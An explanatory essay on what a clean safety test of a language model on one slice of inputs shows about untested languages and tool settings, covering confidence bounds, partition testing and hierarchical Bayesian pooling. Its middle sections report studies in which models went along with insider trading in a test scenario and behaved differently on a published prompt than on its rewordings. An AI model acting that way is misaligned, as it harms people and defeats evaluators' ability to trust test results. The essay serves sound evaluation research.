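# What a clean safety test on one group of inputs shows about the groups not tested

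## What a test on one slice measures and what it leaves open

Developers usually run safety tests on a language model (a program that produces text in reply to text) before releasing it. They send it requests it should refuse or handle with care, and count how often it fails to do so. No such test covers everything users will later send, so anyone who relies on one has to use the tested inputs to infer how the model will behave on the rest.

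Suppose a developer tests a chat model on 300 harmful requests in English, such as requests for help with fraud or making a weapon, and the model refuses all of them. The developer then releases it to people who write in Hindi, Portuguese and Yoruba as well as English, some of whom connect it to software tools that let it send email, run code or delete files. The developer can work out part of what the test shows about the released system's safety by arithmetic. The rest depends on how similar the developer believes the tested and untested requests are.

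A *slice* is a group of inputs that share a defined feature, such as a language, topic, format or setting. For example, harmful requests in English typed into a plain chat window form one slice. The *failure rate* of a slice is the probability that the system behaves unsafely on an input drawn at random from it. A *safe slice* has a failure rate below a threshold set in advance, and a *clean result* is a test on a slice in which the tester saw no failure. The *deployment distribution* is the mix of inputs the system meets in real use. Software engineers have long called this the operational profile, and *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to language models.

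The failure rate depends on what the tester counts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) takes an example from Claude 2's model card, the fact sheet that accompanies the model. Anthropic sent the model 328 prompts, sampled five responses to each, and reported that four prompts, about 1.2 per cent, had a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Users receive individual responses, but readers can't calculate the rate per response because the card doesn't give the number of such responses among the 1,640.

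A clean result is defined by what the testers saw, so it also depends on how well they could detect failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who pool medical studies, advises asking of any report of zero events how thorough the detection was, how many patients the researchers followed, and for how long. Similar questions apply to tests of a model's refusals. If the person or program grading the replies catches only half of the unsafe ones, an upper bound of 1 per cent on the rate of detected failures implies an upper bound of 2 per cent on the actual failure rate.

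### The bound on the tested slice

Suppose the grading is perfect and the slice has a failure rate p. Then n independent random tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. If the English slice had a failure rate of 5 per cent, 300 tests would almost never all pass. At 1 per cent they would all pass about 5 times in 100, and at 0.1 per cent about 74 times in 100.

The usual upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5 per cent chance. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

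p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For n = 300 the exact formula gives 0.99 per cent and the rule gives 1 per cent. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule for samples above 30 to surgeons reporting series of operations without complications. The rule slightly overestimates the bound in small samples. With 20 clean tests it gives 15 per cent, and the exact bound is 13.9 per cent.

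The 95 per cent attached to this bound describes the method. If the true rate were above the bound, a test of this size would come out clean less than 5 per cent of the time. To turn that into a probability about the rate itself, an assessor needs a prior, which states how probable the various failure rates were before the test. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, found that only two of the common "neutral" priors reproduce the rule. They also object to treating 3 as a reasonable ceiling on the number of future events. If the true rate is 1 per cent, a second run of 300 tests will show more than three failures about a third of the time.

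A clean result is much stronger evidence against common failures than against rare ones. Kaur compares two possible failure rates for a model, one twice the other, after a clean test of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used test set AdvBench. If the rates are 1 per cent and 0.5 per cent, the clean result is nearly 14 times as probable under the lower rate, which is substantial evidence for it. If they are 0.1 and 0.05 per cent, the result is only about 1.3 times as probable under the lower rate. The number of prompts needed therefore depends on how low the failure rate must be for a slice to count as safe. To exclude failure rates of 1 per cent or more at the 95 per cent confidence level, a developer needs a clean result on 299 prompts. Excluding rates of 0.1 per cent or more takes 2,995. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts.

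All of this assumes that the tests are drawn randomly from the slice and are independent of one another, and both conditions are stricter than they sound. In a random test set, each input's chance of selection is proportional to how often it occurs in the slice. For the English slice, the developer would have to sample from the harmful English requests that the model will actually receive, which is hard to do before release. Writing 300 requests that seem typical is not random sampling. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 17.1 per cent used any random sampling and 7.0 per cent used only random sampling. About 39 per cent took at least some of their material from data that was conveniently available, which can make scores misleading. In one of the paper's examples, a mathematics exam taken without calculators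 uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it is a poor guide to its arithmetic with larger numbers.

Tests are independent when the outcome of one does not change the chance of failure in the next. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues secure independence by assuming that every task starts in a fresh session with no memory of earlier ones, and they note that long conversations and work with tools break this assumption. Independence also fails when a human attacker adapts. By Kaur's count, an expert who sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the reply to the last, has run only one trial. Prompts written from a shared template tend to pass or fail together, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent prompts. And if the developer adjusted the model until it refused all 300 requests, the clean result mostly reflects that adjustment.

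### From the slice to the whole

Suppose the developer has met all these conditions, so that the failure rate on English chat is at most 1 per cent. The overall failure rate is a weighted sum over slices:

overall rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_kp_k,

where each w is a slice's share of the deployment distribution, each p is its failure rate, and the shares add up to 1. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues combine success rates for different kinds of task in the same way, with weights from the operational profile.

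Say that 60 per cent of the harmful requests the model will meet come in English through plain chat, and 40 per cent come in other languages or with tools attached. The developer has tested none of that 40 per cent. Without an assumption about it, its failure rate could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, and the most the developer can claim is

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 100% = 40.6%.

After 300 tests without a failure, then, the data are compatible with a system that behaves unsafely on two harmful requests in five. Hardly anyone would believe this of a real model. But the reason for disbelieving it does not lie in the test results, and more tests of the same kind barely move the figure:

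| Clean tests on the English slice | Bound on the English slice | Bound on the overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 45.7% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 40.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 40.06% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 40.01% |

A few tests elsewhere do far more. If the developer draws 30 requests at random from the untested 40 per cent and the model refuses them all, the bound on that part falls to 9.5 per cent and the bound on the whole to about 4.4 per cent. (Since two separate 95 per cent bounds now have to hold at once, the confidence in the total drops to 90 per cent or so.)

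Engineers who build safety arguments for machine-learning components sometimes assume the worst case for untested inputs. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, consider a component that recognises stop signs for a vehicle on public streets in Germany. It must miss a sign without warning in no more than 0.2 per cent of cases. The vehicle might cross into France, or Germany might redesign its signs, and nobody can test every such situation, so they count every input from outside the intended setting as a failure. If 0.05 per cent of inputs come from outside, the component's failure rate in the tests must be no higher than about 0.15 per cent. This approach works only because the untested share is so small. If that share were 0.3 per cent, it would exceed the target whatever the test results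 inside Germany, and in the chat model's case it is 40 per cent.

Even the 40.6 per cent bound assumes that the developer knows the shares and that the 300 requests represent English use. Without these assumptions, there is no bound. To show this, Kaur supposes that all the failures lie in a region of inputs that the test almost never samples and users almost always visit. The test comes out clean, but the system fails nearly every time. Ruling this out requires what she calls a linking assumption, a premise that ties the test distribution to the deployment distribution.

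In principle, the developer could avoid the problem by sampling from the whole deployment distribution, but the samples have to come from real use, and before release there isn't any. With 300 random draws from everything users send, in every language and setting, a clean result would bound the overall failure rate at 1 per cent without assuming that Yoruba resembles English. That bound would still protect small groups badly, because a language with 1 per cent of the traffic could fail on every request without pushing the overall rate past 1 per cent. Drug-safety specialists face the same difficulty with patients. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of their methods, notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups by age or sex. The n is then the number of patients in the subgroup. A trial of 3,000 people without an adverse event gives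 a bound of 0.1 per cent for the trial population, but if only 30 of them were over eighty, the bound for people over eighty is nearly 10 per cent.

Some researchers limit their claims to the kinds of input they sampled. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026), on translating plain English into a formal language for engineering designs, reports no failures in 604 cases and an upper bound of about 0.5 per cent on the failure rate. It limits this claim to cases from the mixture it tested and does not extend it to arbitrary inputs. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), on checking an automated evaluator for false positives, found none in 20 components and likewise offers no guarantee for untested classes of component. These limits are correct, but they don't much help a developer decide whether to release a model to people outside the sample.

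### Three kinds of similarity

To claim more, the developer has to make an assumption about how similar the other inputs are to English chat. If the failure rate outside English chat is no higher than the bound inside it, the overall bound is 1 per cent. If the rate may be five times that bound, the overall bound is 2.6 per cent, and if it may be ten times, 4.6 per cent. The 300 clean tests cannot show which of these assumptions is right.

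Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues build a belief of this kind into their model. They let results on Python tasks inform the estimate for C++ tasks, on the assumption that the two draw on shared skills, and they treat coding and law as unrelated. An assessor who disagreed would get different estimates from the same data, which is a good reason to write the belief down. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, which is about estimating the chance of events that have not yet happened, advises being "candid" rather than "conservative". It recommends that analysts state what they believe and why, since even supposedly neutral starting points can lead to conflicting advice.

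For the chat model, the belief comes in three parts, and each can be wrong while the others hold.

One of the developer's assumptions is that untested requests in the English slice resemble the 300 tested ones. A software tester makes a similar assumption when running one input from a class to represent the rest. If a few odd phrasings get past the model and none of them was in the sample, the slice is less safe than it looks.

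Another uncertainty is whether a model behaves similarly across slices. A model that refuses in English may not refuse in Yoruba, and one that declines to write a fraudulent email may still send one when it has an email account. A larger English sample does not reduce this uncertainty, because the question is how the slices relate.

Testers also write differently from users, and they may choose a different mix of requests. If only the mix differs, the developer can reweight the results to match real traffic, as long as the test included every kind of request users make. Reweighting fails if the model responds differently to a tester's wording of a request than to a user's. A developer could test in forty languages, find no failures, and still learn little about how the model responds to users if the same contractor wrote every prompt in a style no user would type.

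## One test per class: relying on similarity inside a slice

Software testers relied on similarity inside a slice long before language models existed, because nobody can run a program on every possible input. In partition testing, they group inputs that the program should treat alike into classes, run one or a few from each class, and assume that the program would handle the rest the same way. For a program that calculates income tax, a tester might try one income from each tax band.

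If every class is *homogeneous*, meaning that either all its inputs pass or all of them fail, then one passing input shows that its whole class passes, and one passing input from each class proves the program correct. Weyuker and Ostrand (1980), in *Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains*, called such a class "revealing" because any input from it will reveal a fault if the class has one.

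The assumption that all the classes are homogeneous later became known as the *uniformity hypothesis*. Hierons, in *Comparing Test Sets and Criteria in the Presence of Hypotheses*, puts it this way: if any input in a class leads to a failure, all of them do. Bernot, Gaudel and Marre (1991), in *Software Testing based on Formal Specifications*, fit it into a general scheme:

hypotheses about the program + success on the tests ⇒ the program is correct.

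The stronger a tester's hypotheses about a program, the fewer tests they need. A tester who assumes nothing has to run every input, while assuming that the program is correct removes the need for tests. Useful testing lies between these extremes, and Bernot and colleagues complain that testers usually leave their hypotheses unstated.

Hierons also points out that under the uniformity hypothesis a second test from the same class adds nothing. If harmful English requests formed a homogeneous class, the developer who ran 300 of them would have learned nothing from the last 299. But hardly anyone believes that all such requests are interchangeable. By running 300 tests, the developer has already replaced the uniformity hypothesis with a weaker one, that 300 random requests represent the slice.

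### Why testers cannot build perfect classes

Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, show that perfectly homogeneous classes exist for every program but are no use to a tester. Their example is a program that reads the lengths of three sides and names the type of triangle. Suppose the tester groups inputs by both the answer the program should give and the answer it actually gives. One class then holds the equilateral triangles that the program calls equilateral, and another holds the isosceles triangles that it calls equilateral. Every class is homogeneous. But to pick a test from a faulty class, the tester must already know which triangles the program gets wrong, and showing that the faulty classes are empty requires a proof of correctness, which would make the tests unnecessary. Someone could likewise sort harmful requests into those a model refuses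 and those it answers, but defining the classes this way wouldn't help them find out which requests the model answers.

The classes that testers can build in practice mix inputs the program handles correctly with inputs on which it fails. When the program fails on an input from a class that passed its test, a finer division would always have separated the good inputs from the bad, but the tester learns where to divide the class only after the failure, which is too late to help.

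In a mixed class, the number of tests matters a great deal. If 1 per cent of the inputs fail, one random test misses the fault 99 times in 100, while a set of 300, as in the English example, misses it only about 5 times in 100. Suppose an assessor starts by thinking the class is equally likely to be free of faults or 1 per cent faulty. One clean test raises the probability that it is free of faults from 50 per cent to 50.3 per cent, and 300 clean tests raise it to about 95 per cent.

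### Partition testing against random testing

Even with mixed classes, one might expect partition testing to beat random testing, since it guarantees that no class goes untested. Hamlet and Taylor compared the two methods by the probability of finding at least one failure with the same total number of tests. For n random tests and an overall failure rate θ, that probability is 1 − (1 − θ)^n. If class i has failure rate θᵢ and receives nᵢ tests, partition testing finds one with probability

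1 − (1 − θ₁)^n₁ × (1 − θ₂)^n₂ × … × (1 − θ_k)^n_k.

Hamlet and Taylor started from a 1984 simulation by Duran and Ntafos, which had found surprisingly little difference between partition testing and random testing. In one version there are 25 classes with one test each. Each class has a 2 per cent chance of being bad, with a failure rate above 98 per cent, and otherwise its failure rate is below 4.9 per cent. Hamlet and Taylor varied the proportion of bad classes, the failure rates in good and bad classes, the number of classes and the number of tests in each. Partition testing was always more effective, but random testing was at least 80 per cent as effective in every case. When a tenth of the classes were bad, for example, partition testing found a failure 93 per cent of the time and random testing 85 per cent. Duran and Ntafos had calculated that random testing needed only 32 tests to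 match 25 partitioned ones.

More surprisingly, it hardly mattered how alike the inputs in a class were. When Hamlet and Taylor let the failure rates of the bad classes range from 20 to 100 per cent instead of 90 to 100 per cent, partition testing lost at most 22 per cent of its effectiveness. It mattered much more whether the classes singled out inputs that were likely to fail. They simulated 24 "hidden" classes, which random tests seldom reach, alongside one exposed class. When each hidden class had at least a 1 per cent chance of having all its inputs fail, partition testing was clearly better at low overall failure rates. When that chance fell to 0.1 per cent, random testing did significantly better, because most of the partition tests went to small classes that contained no failures.

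Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, studied the same comparison mathematically. As Chen, Tse and Yu (2001) explain their results in *Proportional sampling strategy*, partition testing does well when it gathers the failing inputs into a class where they are dense. It can do many times worse than random testing when the failures lie in classes that the tester samples too lightly. Most of the conditions Weyuker and Jeng found depend on failure rates that nobody knows before testing. The exception is that partition testing is at least as likely as random testing to find a failure if all classes are the same size and get the same number of tests. If the failing inputs are also spread equally among the classes, the two methods are equally good.

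Real classes are rarely the same size. Chan, Chen and Tse (1997), in *On the Effectiveness of Test Case Allocation Schemes in Partition Testing*, describe a later generalisation by Chen and Yu, in which the tester gives each class tests in proportion to its size. This also never does worse than random testing, wherever the failures are, while any other allocation relies on a guess about where they are.

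Suppose that 1 per cent of all inputs fail, and that a tester has 100 tests to divide between a large class with 90 per cent of the inputs and a small class with 10 per cent. The chances of finding at least one failure are:

| Where the failures lie | 100 random tests | 90 tests in the large class, 10 in the small | 50 tests in each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in the small class | 63% | 65% | 99.5% |
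| All in the large class | 63% | 63% | 43% |

A tester who suspects that the failures are in the small class should split the tests equally between the classes. If the suspicion is right, the tests will almost certainly find them. But if all 100 tests pass, the tester has ruled out little except failures in the small class, because an equal split would miss failures in the large class 57 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for random testing.

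That is why Hamlet and Taylor recommend partitioning for finding faults but distrust it as a source of confidence. They propose "suspicion testing", which concentrates on the parts of a program most likely to be wrong, such as routines written by the least experienced programmer or routines with a history of failure. They also think partitioning is the only way to find catastrophic failures too rare to show up in random tests. But once the developers have fixed the suspected faults, the tests that exposed them are no longer evidence about anything else. By their estimate, passing one test in each of 100 classes gives high confidence only that a program fails less than about once in 25 uses. For 99 per cent confidence that it fails less than once in a million uses, the tester needs about 4.6 million clean tests drawn from the operational profile, a difference too large to make up by choosing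 the classes well.

Dividing the inputs can make assurance harder. If a tester wants the probability of a fault anywhere in 20 classes to be at most 0.1 per cent, the probability for each class has to be at most about 0.005 per cent. Hamlet and Taylor call this "divide and founder", though they consider the model behind it more questionable than their comparison of failure rates.

*A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) argues that some earlier conclusions about the inefficiency of partitioning were wrong. That dispute is about how efficiently testers can generate tests. Even with a better way of finding faults, the tester of a clean program would still need a large number of representative tests.

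### Whether prompts in a slice are alike

A language model's output is usually partly random, so the model may refuse a request on one try and comply on the next. Each prompt therefore has its own failure rate, whereas an input to a conventional program usually either always passes or always fails. Prompts in a slice are then alike if they all have roughly the same failure rate.

Repeating a few prompts can replace trying new ones only when the prompts in a slice fail at similar rates. In a slice with a failure rate of 1 per cent, every prompt might fail once in a hundred tries, or one prompt in a hundred might always fail while the rest never do. If a developer tries 300 different prompts once each, the chance of missing the problem is about 5 per cent in both cases. If the developer instead tries 3 prompts 100 times each, the chance is still about 5 per cent in the first case but 97 per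 cent in the second.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) compared collecting three replies to each prompt, as a typical benchmark might, with collecting 100. It tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B on 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories such as fraud and weapons. The three-reply run gave a safe reply 1 point, a reply without a clear refusal half a point, and a harmful or incoherent reply nothing. The 100-reply run counted everything except a safe reply as a failure. Both runs used a temperature of 0, which leaves the least randomness in the choice of words. With three replies per prompt, Gemma and GPT-OSS looked almost equally safe, scoring 0.978 and 0.989. With 100 replies per prompt, Gemma failed 19.5 per cent of the time and GPT-OSS 7.8 per cent.

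The number of replies per prompt can't by itself explain these numbers, although Broadwater concludes that shallow testing hides real differences between models. Taking more replies makes an average more precise but doesn't systematically raise or lower it. In the run with 100 replies per prompt, 80.5 per cent of Gemma's replies were safe and 14.1 per cent lacked a clear refusal, which comes to about 0.88 on the benchmark's scale. Three replies to each of the same 90 prompts should have given a score close to that. The gap between 0.88 and 0.978 is too large to be chance, so something besides the number of replies probably differed between the runs.

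The failure rates also depend heavily on what counts as a failure. Only 5.4 per cent of Gemma's replies and 1.3 per cent of GPT-OSS's were harmful. Most of Gemma's other failures lacked an explicit refusal, and the automated judge, GPT-4o mini, had instructions to fail such replies even when they were safe or academic in tone. Most of GPT-OSS's failures were gibberish.

For every model, fewer prompts went without a failure over 100 replies than over three. This would be expected if some prompts fail only occasionally, though any other differences between the runs may also have contributed. The averages don't show whether a fifth of the prompts made Gemma fail every time or all of them made it fail a fifth of the time. A preliminary run hints that the prompts were not alike. At the same temperature, on different prompts with a similar mix of categories, Gemma failed only about 5.5 per cent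 of the time. Broadwater meant that run only for choosing the test settings, so the comparison is rough, but interchangeable prompts should not produce rates as far apart as 5.5 and 19.5 per cent.

A more direct way to check whether prompts are alike is to keep the request the same and change the wording. *Published Safety Prompts May Create Evaluation Blind Spots* (Henselmans and Libert, 2026) reports doing this for a well-known test scenario, first published in November 2023, in which a model has an opportunity for insider trading and should refuse. The longer account, Aithos' *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, describes 200 rewordings with the same meaning, 50 each that were much shorter, slightly shorter, slightly longer and much longer than the original. Each model received the original and every rewording 100 times.

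Llama 3.3 went along with the insider trading in more than 85 per cent of runs on the original prompt. It almost never did so on the much shorter versions, but its violation rates on the other rewordings were high and varied widely. Qwen 3 went along with it in about 31 per cent of runs on the original. Its rate was similar on rewordings of about the same length and close to zero on much shorter or much longer ones. The report's summary describes both models as refusing most of the rewordings, though the detailed results for Llama 3.3 are more mixed.

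These results are strong evidence that requests with the same meaning do not form a homogeneous class for either model. A developer who tested Llama 3.3 on one of the much shorter versions would probably see no failures in 30 tries, even though it fails most of the time on the original. *Minor Wording Changes, Major Shifts in AI Behavior* (Henselmans and Prinzhorn, 2025), an earlier study of an insider-trading scenario, found that changing only the phrasing and formatting raised three models' violation rates from zero to between 70 and 88 per cent.

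The evidence for the cause is much weaker. Henselmans and Libert suspect that the published prompt entered the training data of the newer models and created a blind spot around it. But several older models also failed most often on or near the original wording, and Aithos accepts that some of them finished training before the prompt was published. A simpler explanation is that researchers tend to publish prompts that make models misbehave, and a prompt selected for that reason will usually produce more failures than its rewordings, whether or not a model has seen it.

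Claude Sonnet 4 refused every version in every run, more than 20,000 runs in total. For judging how the model responds to new wordings, however, the relevant sample size is 200, the number of versions. If those versions were a random sample of the ways people might phrase the scenario, the rule of three would put the share of phrasings that reliably cause a failure below about 1.5 per cent. Because they all reword a single scenario, the bound does not extend to other kinds of insider trading, let alone other kinds of fraud.

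## How a clean slice changes the probability that another slice is safe

Claude Sonnet 4's clean record covers many wordings of one scenario. In a small probability model, how much a clean result changes the probability that a different slice is safe depends on how closely the assessor thinks the two slices are related.

### The two-slice model

Let slice A be harmful requests in English chat and slice B the same kinds of request in Yoruba. Before testing, the assessor gives each slice the same probability s of being safe. The *slice correlation*, written φ, measures how strongly the assessor expects the two to be safe or unsafe together. At φ = 0, learning whether one slice is safe doesn't change the probability that the other is safe, and at φ = 1, the slices are either both safe or both unsafe.

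Formally, φ is the correlation between two variables, one per slice, that equal 1 if the slice is safe and 0 if it is unsafe. Each has variance s(1 − s), so their covariance is φs(1 − s), and

P(A and B both safe) = s² + φs(1 − s).

Dividing by s, the probability that A is safe, gives

P(B safe | A safe) = s + φ(1 − s).

The assessor's initial doubt about B was 1 − s. Complete certainty that A is safe removes only the fraction φ of that doubt. For s = 0.8:

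| φ | P(B safe) at the start | P(B safe) once A is known to be safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

These values of s and φ are illustrative, like those in the calculations that follow, and don't describe any real language model.

A positive φ can also be read as the probability that the slices share a cause. In this reading, a single cause makes both slices safe or both unsafe with probability φ, and otherwise separate causes determine each one. If A is safe, a shared cause makes B safe too, while separate causes leave B with its original probability s of being safe. Averaging the two cases gives φ × 1 + (1 − φ) × s, which is the same formula.

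Finding that A is unsafe changes the estimate much more than finding that A is safe. It lowers the probability that B is safe to s(1 − φ). With s = 0.8 and φ = 0.5, the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.40, whereas a safe A raises it only to 0.90, because the assessor already expected A to be safe.

### The ceiling on what tests of A can show

No finite test makes the assessor certain about A. Suppose that an unsafe slice fails on 1 per cent of inputs and a safe slice never fails. An unsafe A would pass 300 independent tests with probability 0.99^300, or about 0.049. By Bayes' rule, 300 clean tests raise the probability that A is safe from 0.8 to

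0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.049) = 0.988.

If a stands for this new probability, the probability that B is safe becomes

s + φ(a − s).

B therefore gains φ times whatever A gained. With φ = 0.5 that is 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.188, or about 0.894.

| Clean tests on A | P(A safe) | P(B safe), φ = 0.5 | P(B safe), φ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 30 | 0.844 | 0.822 | 0.840 |
| 100 | 0.916 | 0.858 | 0.905 |
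| 300 | 0.988 | 0.894 | 0.969 |
| 1,000 | over 0.999 | 0.900 | 0.980 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.900 | 0.980 |

At φ = 0.5, the probability that B is safe never exceeds 0.90, however many clean tests the developer runs on A. The first 300 tests raise it almost to that limit. More English tests can't reduce the remaining doubt, which is about whether Yoruba resembles English.

If the probability that B, the Yoruba slice, is safe starts at 0.8, about 81 clean tests in Yoruba would raise it to 0.90. Further clean Yoruba tests would keep raising it towards 1, whereas English tests cannot raise it above 0.90 at φ = 0.5, however many are run. The 300 English tests raise the probability as much as about 74 clean Yoruba tests would.

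The ceiling doesn't depend on safe slices being perfect. If a safe slice fails on 0.1 per cent of inputs, the probability after 300 clean tests drops from 0.894 to 0.892, but the ceiling is still 0.90.

How much a clean slice can raise the probability that another is safe depends on the probabilities the two slices start with. Suppose the assessor was 95 per cent sure that English was safe and 80 per cent sure that Yoruba was. The probability that both are safe can't exceed 0.80, so becoming certain about English can raise the probability for Yoruba to at most 0.80 / 0.95, or 0.842, whatever the correlation. A clean result therefore has the least room to raise the probabilities for other slices when the developer tests the slice they already trust most.

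A similar limit appears in work on self-driving vehicles. Engineers use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor commits to a few beliefs and calculates with the least favourable prior that fits them. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes using it to draw on failure-free operation and experience with earlier, similar systems. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies it to a vehicle that moves from one operating context to another.

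In the paper's example, the assessor starts with a confidence of 0.8 that the vehicle is safe enough, and the vehicle completes 200 scenarios in the new context without a failure. With no evidence from the old context, confidence in the new one is 0.844. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old context raises it to about 0.899, where it levels off at a limit set partly by the prior beliefs. The paper bases its parameter φ on how often adverse scenarios occur in each context, so the two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable. But its calculation also shows that tests in the new context raise confidence more than tests in the old one.

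### Failure rates that vary by degree

"Safe" and "unsafe" are crude categories, so an assessor may prefer to work with the failure rate p. Statisticians often convert p to *log-odds*, ln(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value and so suit a normal distribution. Suppose the assessor's beliefs about the log-odds of failure for A and B follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. Learning A's exact failure rate then leaves a fraction 1 − ρ² of the variance in B's log-odds. At ρ = 0.9, 19 per cent of the variance remains, and the standard deviation is still 44 per cent of what it was. At ρ = 0.5, the standard deviation is still 87 per cent of what it was, so exact knowledge of A hardly narrows the range for B.

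For example, suppose the assessor's central guess for each slice is a failure rate of 1 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in log-odds. Very extensive testing then establishes that A's rate is 0.1 per cent. B's central estimate moves by ρ times as much as A's did, measured in log-odds:

| ρ | Central estimate for B | 95% range for B | P(B's rate is below 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.05% to 16% | 50% |
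| 0.5 | 0.32% | 0.02% to 3.9% | 81% |
| 0.9 | 0.13% | 0.04% to 0.45% | over 99% |

In this version, unlike the two-state one, an unusually low failure rate on A also lowers the expected rate on B, but the estimate for B is imprecise. At ρ = 0.5, a developer who knows that the failure rate in English is one in a thousand requests still can't rule out a rate nearly forty times as high in Yoruba.

The two correlations are on different scales. If the safety threshold is at the median of the assessor's prior (s = 0.5), a ρ of 0.9 corresponds to a φ of about 0.71. An assessor who reports a correlation of 0.9 should therefore say which kind it is.

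### Partial pooling

Real evaluations usually include some tests on many slices, often in very unequal numbers. *Partial pooling* moves each slice's estimate towards the average of related slices, and moves it further when the slice has few tests of its own. It is a compromise between estimating each slice only from its own tests, which gives erratic results where tests are few, and combining all the tests, which hides differences between slices.

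HIP-LLM, the method that Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues propose, works this way on three levels. Subdomains such as Python coding sit inside domains such as coding, and the domains together make up the whole language model. For each subdomain, the tester counts C successes in N tasks. All subdomains in a domain share a prior with two parameters, the average success rate μ and the pooling strength ν. The strength works like a number of imaginary earlier tests. If μ and ν are known, the estimate for a subdomain is

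(C + μν) / (N + ν).

In a safety example, the domain could be chat in different languages and a success a safe reply. The average success rate is 90 per cent, but in Yoruba the model passes 14 of 20 tests, or 70 per cent. The estimate for Yoruba is 72 per cent with a pooling strength of 2, 80 per cent with a strength of 20, and 87 per cent with a strength of 100. If the model had passed 1,400 of 2,000 tests, the estimate would be 71 per cent even at a strength of 100, because that many tests outweigh the prior.

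If nobody has tested Yoruba, its estimate is the domain average of 90 per cent, and the strength ν determines only how far the true rate might lie from that average. One standard deviation is 17 percentage points when ν is 2, 7 points when it is 20 and 3 points when it is 100. These figures assume that the assessor knows the average exactly. More tests in other languages would make the estimate of the average more precise but would not reduce how far Yoruba's true rate might lie from it, so the ceiling applies here too.

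μ and ν are unknown, so HIP-LLM gives them prior distributions, which it updates with the results from every subdomain in the domain. Good results in Python raise the estimated average for coding, which in turn raises the estimate for C++.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues don't ask the assessor to settle on one prior. The prior on μ has two parameters, a and b, and the prior on ν has two more. The assessor gives a range for each of the four, and the method reports the highest and lowest results that any combination produces. In their baseline experiments these ranges are wide. For a fixed ν, the correlation between the success rates of two subdomains works out as

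(ν + 1) / (ν + 1 + a + b).

With ν set to its prior mean, the baseline ranges allow correlations from about 0.04 to about 0.93, so they cover assessors who think the subdomains are almost unrelated and those who think they are nearly the same.

Turning a belief into ranges requires care. In one of the paper's examples, an assessor expects a success rate between 80 and 90 per cent and expresses this by letting a range from 8 to 18 and b from 2 to 4. But a = 8 with b = 4 gives an expected rate of 67 per cent, well below what the assessor believes.

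In HIP-LLM, test results from one domain do not affect the estimate for another. Clean chat tests will therefore change the estimate for tool use only if the assessor files both under one domain. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave this choice to the user, who can join two domains under a new heading if they seem related. That is reasonable, but it makes the estimate for tool use depend partly on how the assessor arranges the domains.

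HIP-LLM builds on HiBayES (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), an earlier method from the UK AI Security Institute. HiBayES also uses partial pooling, but with a single prior, and it pools across domains as well as within them. In one demonstration, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, and HiBayES estimated its success rates at 47 per cent for coding and 84 per cent for reasoning. A plain average over all the questions would be about 78 per cent, because most of them test reasoning, whereas HiBayES puts the overall rate midway between the two domains. Neither overall figure predicts success in use unless its weights match the mix of questions users ask, so HIP-LLM takes its weights from the operational profile.

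The HiBayES prior strongly assumes that domains are similar. In this demonstration, the expected standard deviation between domains is around 0.1 in log-odds. If the average failure rate were 1 per cent, that would put 95 per cent of domains between about 0.8 and 1.2 per cent. The part of the prior that governs how much domains differ is therefore neither "mildly informative", as Luettgau and colleagues call their priors, nor non-informative, as Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues call them. Coding and reasoning turned out to be 1.8 apart in log-odds, which would require a standard deviation of about 0.9, nine times the expected value.

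The prior did little harm in the demonstration because thousands of answers in each domain outweighed it. An untested domain would have had no answers of its own to do so. HiBayES users can choose a wider prior, and they should when applying the method to an untested slice.

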